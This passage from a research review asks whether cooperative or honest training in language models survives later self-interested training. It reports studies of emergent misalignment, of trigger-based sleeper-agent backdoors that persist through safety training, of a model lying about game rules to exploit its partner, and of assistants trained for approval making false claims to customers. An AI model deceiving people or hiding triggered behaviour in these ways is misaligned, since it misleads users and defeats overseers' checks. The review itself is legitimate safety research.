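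Still, a preference for one label can't explain everything, because models trained with the deontological reward responded differently depending on what their partner had just done. The fine-tuned models also made similar choices when the prompt described the payoffs in sentences. When the prompt described two flatmates deciding whether to clean, with no points involved, their choices moved closer to random, though the selfish models still leaned towards leaving the work to the other person. Even in this prompt, the cooperative option had the lower-numbered label. *MoralReason* (2025), a later study of moral training for language models, objects more broadly that Tennant and colleagues' training and test games are too similar to show that the moral framework generalizes.

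All this weakens the conclusion that prosocial training changed a selfish disposition. In some of the unlearning, the model may have switched from the second label to the first, which would probably be easy to reverse.

### The missing reverse order

Tennant and colleagues did not test the reverse order, in which a model is trained to cooperate and then rewarded for its own score. That run would not simply mirror theirs. Cooperation might be lost more slowly than selfishness was, because the point gap is smaller under the game reward. But the prompt includes a request for the highest possible score. The model learned to cooperate under prosocial rewards despite that request, whereas later training on the game reward would push in the same direction as the request.

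Several later studies use similar rewards, but none deliberately trains cooperation first and self-interest second. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained Gemma and Llama models with up to 27 billion parameters on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Some runs used only the game payoff and others added moral rewards, but each started from the original chat model. Singh then tried to break the moral training with prompts that assigned the model an unethical role, which tests resistance to instructions rather than to further training. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used supervised fine-tuning to produce a self-interested version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and, separately, a moral one. *CoopShift* (2026) follows cooperation across successive training stages, but these are the ordinary stages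 of released models and don't include deliberate training in cooperation followed by training on payoffs.

*Pedagogical Games* tests how far moral training spreads. A model fine-tuned only on numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35 percent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only when the games were repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pool, and when their complexity suited the model's ability. Training on pairwise reciprocity games did not have this effect. Tennant and colleagues used a game of that kind, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so the result adds to the doubt about how broad a disposition they had taught. The abstract of *Pedagogical Games* doesn't mention any later selfish training.

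In these studies, then, whether cooperation learned from moral rewards survives later payoff training remains untested.

### Restoring a misaligned model

Emergent misalignment is a more striking example of a bad disposition that later training can undo. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced this effect at OpenAI and then tried to reverse it.

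The researchers asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They then fine-tuned the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, a fiftieth as many examples as they had used to misalign it. This suppressed most of these answers, leaving 0.1 percent, all from a single ambiguous answer. The same number of training steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5 percent.

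The recovery was less complete across a broader set of bad behaviours. All of them declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in the original domain reverses more of what the model learned from the bad examples, while training in another domain mainly stops it from spreading. A company that used unrelated good examples to remove a sales model's general dishonesty might therefore still have a model that lies to customers.

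They explain the speed by proposing that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some malicious, and that fine-tuning on bad answers makes one of these characters more active. They found that a pattern of internal activity, which they call the toxic persona feature, increased in every misaligned model they examined. Suppressing it made the models behave better without retraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extended this work to four models with public weights. Adjusting single features returned misaligned models to nearly their original behaviour, and adjusting them in the opposite direction made well-behaved models misaligned at rates of up to 62 percent.

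If that is right, the good behaviour was still there in the misaligned model, and a little training was enough to bring it back. But it may be just as easy to remove again, so the success of re-alignment is poor evidence that the restored behaviour will last.

The same experiments provide some evidence about the opposite order, since GPT-4o was well behaved before it was trained on insecure code. Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure examples, keeping the total at 6,000, and found that 75 percent insecure code produced only mild misalignment. For health advice, 25 percent bad answers were enough to produce misalignment. General good conduct therefore persisted through a fair amount of contrary training, whereas 2 percent contrary examples reversed the behaviour of the charter-trained model of Baines and colleagues. The comparison is loose, because those few examples taught exactly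 the choice that Baines and colleagues later tested, while Wang and colleagues measured how far bad behaviour spread.

Earlier training also seemed to protect the model more when the contrary training was RL than when it was supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary models with "helpful-only" versions, which had not learned to refuse harmful requests. Both kinds became misaligned to a similar degree under supervised fine-tuning, but the helpful-only models became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary ones under RL that rewarded incorrect answers. The researchers suggest that the starting model matters more in RL because it generates the answers that training then reinforces. This agrees with the theory in the previous section.

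When only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, the misalignment score was still zero but the toxic persona feature had become noticeably more active, so a model can change internally even when its score is zero.

### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

An older result shows that bad behaviour can be much harder to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that this behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, RL from human feedback and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they only appeared safer.

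Betley and colleagues built their insecure-code dataset from data that Hubinger and colleagues had produced, but the two studies' results differ sharply. About 120 correct examples suppressed emergent misalignment, the malicious behaviour that training on insecure code had spread to other topics, while several kinds of safety training failed to remove the triggered behaviour in Hubinger and colleagues' models.

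The most likely reason is that training changes a behaviour mainly when the model shows it during training. Suppose a model writes safe code unless the prompt contains a certain date. If the date never appears in safety training, the model already answers every training prompt well, so there is little to correct. Adversarial prompts without the date don't help much, because a model that sometimes misbehaves on them can satisfy the training by learning to misbehave only when the exact date appears. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, had no trigger and affected answers on many subjects, so training on ordinary good examples worked against it.

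Conditions in Tennant and colleagues' experiment were even more favourable, because the model showed its selfishness on the same prompt that the researchers kept using, and the new utilitarian reward penalized every defection relative to cooperation. Some selfishness may have remained after the deontological runs. This would be a small version of the trigger problem, with the partner's defection as the trigger, because the deontological reward never discouraged defecting against a partner who had defected.

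Prosocial training is therefore most likely to undo selfishness that appears openly in the situations it covers. A model that has learned to defect only in an announced final round, or only against partners who can't retaliate, could keep that habit through long training on cooperative games if the games never include those situations. Likewise, payoff training on one kind of game may leave cooperation intact in situations the training doesn't cover, unless the selfishness generalizes as the effects of training on insecure code did.

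## Experiments that train cooperative models for their own payoff in games

Piche and colleagues rewarded ordinary chat models for their own points in three games, and every model became greedy. This resembles the order that Tennant and colleagues did not test, with cooperation first and self-interest second, except that these models had not been trained specifically to cooperate. Any cooperation they lost had come from ordinary chat training. In a later test, a model with the same selfish reward learned to cooperate because its partner followed a fixed strategy of reciprocating.

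### The three games

In their iterated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. As in Tennant and colleagues' experiment, the prompt never names the game and uses neutral labels for the moves, here A and B. Each game lasts ten rounds.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. In each round, an item of each kind is worth 1 or 10 points to each player, and the players value at least one kind differently. Both players see all the values and then state how many of each item they want. If together they ask for more than there is, they receive shares in proportion to their requests. Over many rounds, both do best if each item goes to the player who values it more, but in any single round a player gains by asking for everything.

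Trust-and-Split adds communication. The players divide ten coins, and each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends a message and then requests a number of coins, and both see the hands and requests before the next round. Two honest players who always give all the coins to the player with the winning hand average 50 points each per round, compared with 27.5 for two players who always ask for all ten.

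A player gains little by being selfish in this last game. Against an honest partner who shares, a player who always asks for everything averages 52.5 points, 2.5 more than it would get by sharing, while the partner's average falls from 50 to 25.

### The drift to greedy play

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by having each play against itself and rewarding each side only for its own points. They used a version of GRPO that compares games with the same random events, such as the same item values, so that any difference in score comes from the players' choices.

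In the prisoner's dilemma, the models' scores started above the greedy level of 1 point per round and drifted down. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly scored higher than greedy play would, then fell to it, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play. By the end, models asked for as much as possible of every item, including items their partner valued more.

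The partner is a more likely explanation for this than impatience. It was a copy that was itself learning to defect and may not have punished defection reliably at first. Impatience doesn't explain the result because training gave next-round points a weight of 0.9. These payoffs raise the weight at which cooperation becomes the best reply to tit-for-tat, but only from one third to two thirds. The researchers also did little to keep the models near their original behaviour. They left out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model in the prisoner's dilemma and set it very low in the other games.

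One good habit survived in Trust-and-Split, where the models kept telling each other their true hands even though each then asked for all the coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because the partner would ask for everything anyway. When Piche and colleagues later trained a Qwen model against a partner it could deceive, the model learned to lie. The honesty therefore probably lasted only because the reward didn't favor lying.

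### How much cooperation there was to lose

Two players who chose between A and B at random would average 2.25 points per round in this prisoner's dilemma. A starting score above 1 therefore doesn't show that a model was already cooperative.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated at or near 100 percent of the time when the moves were called Cooperate and Defect. When the moves were renamed Circle and Square, all four models tested played a noisy mix of the two. The labels A and B may have had the same effect in the study by Piche and colleagues. If so, some of the decline they observed was a change from near-random play to greedy play, which is weak evidence of how well a cooperative habit lasts.

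*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes a second experiment, which started from clearer cooperation. It used the same small Gemma model as Tennant and colleagues and labelled the moves C and D. With these labels, the model cooperated often at first. When two copies each trained for their own points in 20-round games, they ended up defecting against each other in every run and earned 1.00 point per round.

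Together, the two studies are good evidence that copies of an ordinary model end up defecting against each other when each is trained for its own payoff. They are weaker evidence about a model that developers have trained to cooperate, because such a model rarely defects and RL is slow to reinforce rare moves.

### Rewarding the joint score

Piche and colleagues also trained models in Trust-and-Split with the sum of both players' points as the reward. Paired with each other, these models averaged 49.9 points each, almost the maximum. Paired with models trained for their own points, they got 17.5 and their partners got 50.6.

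The cooperative models scored even lower than the 25 that an honest player who shares would average against a partner that always asks for everything. If the greedy partner did always ask for all ten coins, the two scores imply that the cooperative model received only about a third of the coins in rounds when it had the winning hand, though it could have had half by asking for all of them. Joint-score training thus seems to have produced a model that gave up coins even when doing so lowered the joint score.

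Garcia Segura and colleagues found the same weakness in the prisoner's dilemma. When they rewarded one of the two learners for the sum of both players' points, the stable outcome was that this learner cooperated while its self-interested partner defected.

This matters less when one developer controls every player. *Avalon-M1* (2026), for instance, trains all the agents in a team on a single collective reward. But a model trained this way might stop cooperating if someone later trained it for its own score among greedy partners, because it would gain points immediately by doing so. In the pairing above, switching to greed would have raised the cooperative model's average from 17.5 to 27.5. None of these researchers ran that second stage of training.

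### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method first developed for small networks, to get cooperation that greedy players can't exploit. The method changes how much credit training gives to each move.

The method relies on a quantity called the advantage. A player's advantage in a round is the number of points it collects from that round onwards, with later points counting less, minus the average for comparable games. Ordinary payoff training reinforces a move according to the player's own advantage, *a*. Advantage Alignment instead uses

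a + βγ × b × S.

Here *b* is the partner's advantage in the same round, and *S* is the sum of the player's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more. The constant γ sets how fast a round's weight falls with time, and β sets the strength of the added term.

The added term reinforces moves that benefit the partner when the game has gone well for the player so far (*S* is positive), and moves that hurt the partner when it has gone badly (*S* is negative). This trains the player to return good treatment and retaliate against bad, even in rounds where its own score alone would favour a different move.

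Suppose that β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, and that cooperating gives the player an advantage of −0.5 and its partner an advantage of 1. Payoff training would discourage cooperating. If the player's advantage was 1 in each of the two previous rounds, *S* is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The added term is then about 0.77 and the total is about 0.27, so training with the added term makes cooperation more likely. If the player's advantage was −1 in both rounds, the total is about −1.27, and training discourages cooperation more strongly than payoff training would.

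The researchers had to tune β, the strength of the added term. They used the smallest value that reliably prevented greedy play, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. When β was too large, players could raise the added term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. The method also needs the partner's rewards during training, though the finished model doesn't need them. A company would not normally have those rewards if the partner belonged to someone else.

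The table compares average points per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen models with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | With its own kind | Against a greedy model |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint points | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Models trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from cooperation in return for protection against greedy partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with each other and lost only the first round to a player who always defected. Although they had learned reciprocity, they still took advantage of partners who didn't punish them. In Split No-Comm, they averaged 134 points against unconditional cooperators, who got 102.7.

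In each of the splitting games, 2 of 8 seeds ended in greedy play. Piche and colleagues found that the failing runs had a mismatch between the probabilities calculated when the model generated text and those calculated during training. This corrupted the updates, and the models' language deteriorated. These failures may therefore reflect a technical fault more than the effect of the selfish reward. When the researchers removed the added term, all three seeds in every game became greedy, even though the models still practised against older versions of themselves. The method failed in all three seeds on an Olmo 3 model, whose output became malformed after roughly 400 steps, so all the successes so far are with Qwen 2.5.

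### Selfish training against a frozen partner

In the test most relevant to durability, Piche and colleagues froze a model trained with Advantage Alignment and trained a new model against it, rewarding the new model only for its own points. The new model failed to exploit the frozen model and learned to cooperate. This result is an average over eight seeds.

Selfish training had the opposite effect when the frozen partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, run at low reasoning effort. After about 50 steps in Trust-and-Split, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen learner began to take more than its share, and the gap kept growing. In some rounds it misstated the rules, such as by claiming that scissors beat rock, and told its partner to ask for fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning for arithmetic instead of checking the claim, and accepted this. The learner also began to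 exploit GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, after about 150 steps, though the researchers ran that experiment only once.

The learner's reward was selfish in all these cases, so the differences in cooperation came from the partner's behaviour, as the theory of repeated games predicts. A company that trains a model to maximise its own score could therefore preserve some cooperation by pairing it with partners that reciprocate.

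But the reciprocating model stayed frozen, so the experiment didn't test how durable its own cooperation was. If it had been trained further for its own points, it might at first have kept cooperating, since its partner would reward it for doing so. Its habit of punishing defection seems more vulnerable. Two players who always cooperate never use that habit, so no reward maintains it, and it could fade without changing their scores. If it did, a partner that later tried defecting would earn more points than by cooperating.

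### What a learner picks up from its partner

A model can learn to cooperate with a partner that reciprocates without learning to reciprocate itself. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for this difference in a simulated market where two sellers set prices. The sellers cooperate by both keeping prices high, which benefits them at their customers' expense. Tran and Yu trained small language models with GRPO, rewarding each for its own profit, then forced one seller to cut its price and observed how the other responded.

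When the models trained against copies of themselves, they reached roughly competitive prices within 50 iterations and ignored what their rival did. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned to keep prices near the monopoly level when it trained against a tit-for-tat rival that copied its last price, but only if training counted future profits. When training counted only current profit, it undercut the rival and prices fell to the competitive level.

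Tran and Yu then paired the models trained against tit-for-tat with copies of themselves. In all three seeds, the models kept prices high, but when one cut its price by 10 percent, the other didn't respond, so the cut was profitable. This is probably because tit-for-tat never cuts its price first, so the models had never encountered an unprovoked cut and couldn't learn to respond to one. The new model in the experiment by Piche and colleagues may have the same gap. It might cooperate with its frozen teacher but fail to respond when the next partner exploits it.

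Models trained against a rival that often undercut the monopoly price learned instead to match the cuts, because matching earned more in the next round. In 4 of 9 seeds, two copies of such a model kept prices high and made a 10 percent cut unprofitable. Their prices and profits were nearly identical to those of pairs that never punished cuts, so a developer would have to make one player defect to find out whether cooperation would last.

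The models never learned the full price war that would have stopped this rival from cheating, even though it would have been profitable. They tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses. When the researchers forced it into one response in ten, the models learned it, but mostly only in situations like those where it had been forced. Models trained for self-interest may fail to discover reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma for a similar reason, since punishing a partner can lose them points now and benefits them later only if the partner changes.

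The partner can also keep a learner cooperating when this lowers the learner's own payoff. Garcia Segura and colleagues paired a self-interested learner with a "shaper", a model whose training spans several of the learner's updates, so that the shaper can learn how its moves change the learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cooperated enough to keep the learner cooperating, then gradually stopped. By the end, the shaper earned 3.96 points per round and the learner earned 0.10, less than it would have earned by always defecting. A high cooperation rate from the learner would be a poor sign here, because the shaper was exploiting it.

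When the researchers instead rewarded the shaper most for mutual cooperation, all runs ended in mutual cooperation and the learner averaged 2.86 points. The learner had a selfish reward in both experiments.

### Training with varied partners

A fixed reciprocator may not be necessary. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues found that self-interested RL could lead to cooperation if the learners met sufficiently varied partners. The players were small recurrent networks (128 hidden units) rather than language models, and they learned from game histories.

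Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against simple players. Each simple player had five fixed, randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Games lasted 100 rounds, and learners weren't told whom they were facing. They learned to cooperate with each other both under a standard policy-gradient RL method and under one that used the network's own predictions to plan ahead.

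Weis and colleagues explain the result in stages. Because partners vary, a learner has to work out during each game whom it is facing and adjust. Another learner can exploit this by pushing it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two learners both try to do this, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and their training then reinforces the cooperative play. The researchers tested these stages separately. They first froze an adaptable network and showed that a new one learned to exploit it, then paired two of the exploiting networks and found that they became more cooperative.

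Two further tests support the explanation. The learners ended in mutual defection when the simple players were removed, and also when they were given each opponent's identity from the start. The second result suggests that varied opponents aren't enough to produce cooperation if the learners don't have to infer whom they are playing.

When two exploiting networks trained with the standard method were paired, they moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later returned to defection, depending on the random seed. The researchers expect the approach to extend to large models because these already adapt to the contents of a prompt, but this has not yet been shown. Language models also start with tendencies from pretraining and chat training, and many payoff-training runs use only copies of the same model, the condition that ended in defection here.

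### Payoff training in bargaining

In most bargaining experiments, training a model on selfish reward quickly makes it less accommodating. These experiments are a less direct test of whether cooperation lasts, because a hard bargainer isn't necessarily defecting. Once two sides agree to trade, a lower price only moves money from the seller to the buyer.

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen buyer against a fixed seller. They rewarded the buyer for its share of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. Its opening offers were close to its full budget at first, fell sharply within about 12 iterations, and then became so low that negotiations stalled. With further training, it learned to persuade the seller and reach deals again. The seller's ability to walk away thus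 limited how much the buyer could demand, but did not lead it to make generous offers.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found that RL on bargaining profit made models stronger negotiators but less honest. When the buyer and seller trained together, the outcome favoured the seller, and the two sides' total gain fell below that of untrained models. Any deal in this game realizes the full gain from trade, so the total fell because more negotiations ended without a deal.

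Before payoff training, negotiators who knew more than the other side already scored low on honesty, averaging 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale where 0 means outright lies, 2 means withholding information without lying and 4 means full openness. Chat training had evidently not made the models open when bargaining, and payoff training made them even less open.

### Imitating reciprocity before training for payoff

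Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, came closer to the missing order of training, in which cooperation comes before self-interest. They first trained Gemma and Qwen models to imitate example players. In the prisoner's dilemma, 60 percent of the examples came from reciprocal strategies, such as tit-for-tat and a strategy that cooperates until its partner defects and then always defects, and 27 percent came from players who always defected. They then used RL to raise the models' own payoff against cooperative partners, with penalties for being exploitable, colluding or reducing total welfare.

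After imitation, the Qwen model averaged 1.77 points per round against the cooperative partners, where mutual cooperation is worth 3. RL raised this to 2.38 and reduced hostile players' average advantage over the model from 3.1 to 1.25 points. Both changes are consistent with the model becoming more reciprocal. The Gemma model hardly changed.

Arumugam and colleagues report no run with payoff as the only reward, so the penalties might explain why Qwen didn't become greedier. But it isn't clear that the penalties had much effect. GRPO scores each game relative to its group, so a penalty that is the same for the whole group has no effect. The researchers recognize this problem and say they calculated the exploitability penalty separately for each game, but their printed algorithm gives every game in a group the same penalty.

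If the experiment used the algorithm as printed, the second stage was effectively payoff training against cooperative partners, and it improved Qwen's play instead of making it greedy. That would be the first direct sign that a language model can keep reciprocal habits under a selfish reward, though only for one model with favourable partners. Two more runs, one without the penalties and one against a copy that also trains for its own points, would show whether the penalties or the partners were responsible.

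## Experiments that train models to win customers, votes and attention

A company is more likely to train a model to win over customers than to win a prisoner's dilemma. The reward then comes from an audience that picks the pitch, candidate or post it likes best, which puts honesty at risk more than cooperation. In most of these experiments, training for an audience's approval made models less honest. The effect ranged from a few extra misleading pitches per thousand to false claims in most answers, and its size seems to depend largely on how directly lying increases the reward.

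### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two chat models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. In every prompt, they told the model to be persuasive while staying faithful to a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 personas, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

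For each task, the models were trained with LoRA for one pass through 1,024 items. In the first method, imitation, the personas chose between competing messages about the same item, and the model trained on the one they chose. In the second, text feedback, the model also trained to predict what the personas had thought of the messages, which could teach it why they chose one over another. Neither method directly rewarded dishonesty.

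A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for harm. In sales, it looked for unfair or deceptive practices, which El and Zou call misrepresentation. In the other two tasks, it counted any number that did not appear in the source as disinformation. This measure flags true figures taken from elsewhere and misses false claims that contain no figures. GPT-4o also looked for populist language in campaign statements and for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts in posts.

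The audience chose between messages from the trained and untrained models, and the gain in the table is how far the trained model's share of those choices was above 50 percent. The last two columns give the percentage of messages with each harm before and after training.

| Task and model | Method | Gain (points) | Misrepresentation or disinformation | Populism or unsafe encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
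| Sales, Qwen | Imitation | 0.1 | 0.9 → 1.4 | – |
| Sales, Qwen | Text feedback | 0.5 | 0.9 → 1.3 | – |
| Sales, Llama | Imitation | 6.3 | 2.3 → 2.4 | – |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 5.9 | 2.3 → 2.6 | – |
| Elections, Qwen | Imitation | 2.4 | 5.7 → 7.0 | 26.7 → 30.0 |
| Elections, Qwen | Text feedback | 3.0 | 5.7 → 7.2 | 26.7 → 29.9 |
| Elections, Llama | Imitation | 4.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 | 23.0 → 24.4 |
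| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | 4.9 | 5.1 → 6.4 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Social media, Qwen | Imitation | 5.4 | 1.7 → 4.0 | 1.6 → 1.7 |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 7.5 | 1.7 → 4.8 | 1.6 → 1.9 |
| Social media, Llama | Imitation | 2.8 | 7.8 → 6.6 | 1.0 → 1.2 |
| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 2.4 | 7.8 → 5.5 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The other two comparisons involved Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after either kind of training even though the audience liked them more.

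### Relative and absolute harm

The best-known result from the study is a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts after text feedback. The rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, or about 31 more posts per thousand. Populist language in Qwen's campaign statements rose slightly more in absolute terms after imitation, by about 33 statements per thousand, but the relative rise was only 12.5 percent because such language was already common. Relative figures therefore reflect how rare a harm was before training more than how much of it the training added. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 percent after imitation (about five more pitches per thousand) and by 40 percent after text feedback (about four more).

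The abstract also combines results from different runs. It reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama after imitation and the second from Llama after text feedback. Imitation, which increased sales more, raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 percent. For elections, the 4.9 percent gain comes from Llama after text feedback, while the rises of 22.3 percent in disinformation and 12.5 percent in populism come from Qwen after imitation. In the Llama run that produced the 4.9 percent gain, disinformation rose by 26.2 percent and populism by 8.5 percent. Only the social media figures all come from one model and one method.

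Each persona had to buy one of two products after reading their descriptions, so the 6.3 percent increase in sales means that the trained model won about 56 percent of the choices. The experiment didn't test whether anyone would buy more.

Small absolute changes are also hard to measure. When El and Zou checked GPT-4o's labels by hand, they agreed with 18 of 20 for four of the harms and with 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. Twenty messages are too few to detect a false-alarm rate of 1 or 2 percent, and a rate that low could produce most of the flagged sales pitches. False alarms would affect trained and untrained models alike, unless training changed the style of the messages in a way that triggered more of them.

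### A second audience and a test with people

El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The average gains were mostly larger, but harm rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism increased every time, while the other three harms increased in 5 of 12 comparisons. After training by imitation, for instance, Llama's social media posts gained 5.1 points while disinformation fell by a quarter and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. These results suggest that a model can win an audience without increasing every kind of dishonesty, and that the kinds that increase depend on the audience.

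El and Zou also asked people to choose between pitches from a trained and an untrained model for 49 products. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, close to the simulated result. The researchers treated these choices as independent, although only 38 people made them, so the statistical evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. The test supports the claim that skills learned from simulated customers work on real ones, but it didn't measure whether the pitches misled anybody.

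El and Zou compare this result with a simulated gain of 5.93 points, which is Llama's gain in sales after text feedback. In that run, misrepresentation rose by about 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, that would account for only about a twentieth of the gain. Most of the improvement must have come from something the harm check didn't count, and some of that may still be undesirable. In one example, the untrained model wrote nothing about what a watch case was made of, the imitation-trained model wrote that the materials were "high-quality", and the text-feedback model wrote that they were silicone, which the product description never mentioned. A check for deception could easily miss the vaguer claim. In Qwen's campaign statements, by contrast, populist language increased by more points than the model gained in votes, so it could explain the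 whole gain.

### Whether competition caused the change

The design can show that training on an audience's preferences makes models less honest, despite instructions to be truthful. The models were ordinary chat models before the competitive training began, so the experiments test whether good conduct lasts.

El and Zou's experiment can't show how much of the change came from competition, because it compared the trained models only with the originals, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken some safety behaviors by itself. A useful control would train a third model on messages chosen at random from the same candidates. The lack of this control is more noticeable in Qwen's sales results, where misrepresentation increased without any real gain in sales. That increase could also be due to chance, because the untrained model's misrepresentation rate varied from about 0.7 to 1.1 percent between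 runs.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger experiment, removes the effect of fine-tuning in a different way. Language models argued with British adults about political issues. In one condition, a second model predicted how much each of at least 12 candidate replies would change the person's mind, and the system sent the one predicted to persuade most. The weights of the model that wrote the replies stayed the same. For two Llama models, selecting replies this way raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Selecting for persuasiveness can therefore make a model's output less accurate even without training it.

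The inaccuracy seems to have been mostly a by-product. The chosen replies contained more factual claims, and across the experiments, conditions that led models to make more claims were generally more persuasive but less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. This is consistent with the Llama result, where misrepresentation could have contributed only a little to sales.

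Imitation had the opposite effect in their experiments. Training the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points and had no clear effect on persuasion. One likely reason is that other models, including GPT-4o, wrote some of those conversations, so the Llama models may have picked up more accurate habits along with the persuasive ones. A model that learns from its own winning messages can't gain accuracy from other models in this way.

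In *CHASE* (2026), a study of competition for places in AI search results, simulated writers revised documents over 20 rounds to rank higher with a fixed AI ranker. The features that the ranker favoured became less closely related to independently judged quality. Control experiments, of a kind El and Zou lack, separated this change from the effects of arbitrary rewriting. The study apparently involved no training of model weights.

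Being honest with an audience is also different from cooperating with a rival. Two sellers can keep prices high together while both mislead their customers, or compete fiercely while describing their products truthfully. El and Zou warn of a race to the bottom, which would be a social dilemma among sellers if exaggeration eventually made customers distrust them all. Their experiment doesn't test for this, because each trained model competes against its untrained version, not in a market where every seller adapts.

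### When a lie pays directly

Honesty falls much further when the reward depends on an answer the customer can't check. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants trained with RL for immediate user satisfaction. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer could see only the prices. They varied whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

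When the assistant's information showed that the feature was missing, Llama-3-8B still claimed it was there 11.8 percent of the time before training and 67.9 percent afterward. When the assistant had no information about the feature, false assurances rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. These increases are about twenty times the largest rise in disinformation that El and Zou found. The comparison is partly unfair, because Liang and colleagues deliberately built cases in which the truth would disappoint the customer, and that may seldom be true of an ordinary product description.

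The training seems to have left the model's knowledge largely intact. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that its claims had diverged from those beliefs. Honest reporting therefore looks more suppressed than erased, in the terms used earlier for forgetting. If so, a little honesty training might restore it, though Liang and colleagues didn't try this.

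In a counterexample from customer service, rewarding a model for the outcome the company preferred barely changed how often it lied. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the researchers first checked that the model knew what a customer was owed, such as a refund to a bank card, and then gave it a private business reason to withhold it. Llama-3.1-8B lied in 51 percent of these cases before any further training and in 50 to 53 percent afterward, whether the researchers used imitation, preference tuning or RL.

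This reward may have had so little effect for several reasons. The reward depended on the agent's final action, which a model could sometimes take without saying anything false. In the data collected for imitation and preference tuning, only 10 percent of the original model's conversations ended as the company preferred, so there was little to reinforce. The RL run lasted only 50 steps. The uncertainty was also about eight to ten points in either direction, so the experiment could have missed every increase in El and Zou's table, though it would have detected a change as large as the one in the shopping study.

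Training in the honest direction was more effective. Training the model to imitate conversations that ended with the customer receiving what they were owed cut lying from 51 to 40 percent, with a plausible range for the reduction of 3 to 18 percentage points. Honest outcomes were almost five times as common in the starting data, which may explain much of the difference, so this result is not enough to conclude that honesty is easier to teach than deception.

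### Adding conduct to the training

Training for profit can also improve a seller in ways that don't hurt buyers. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' *Learning to Sell* (2026), a model trained with RL on a seller's profit got better at matching customers with suitable products. The listed evaluation measures included profit, match quality and compliance with the rules of the exchange, but not honesty. A developer relying on them wouldn't notice if some of the profit came from misleading buyers.

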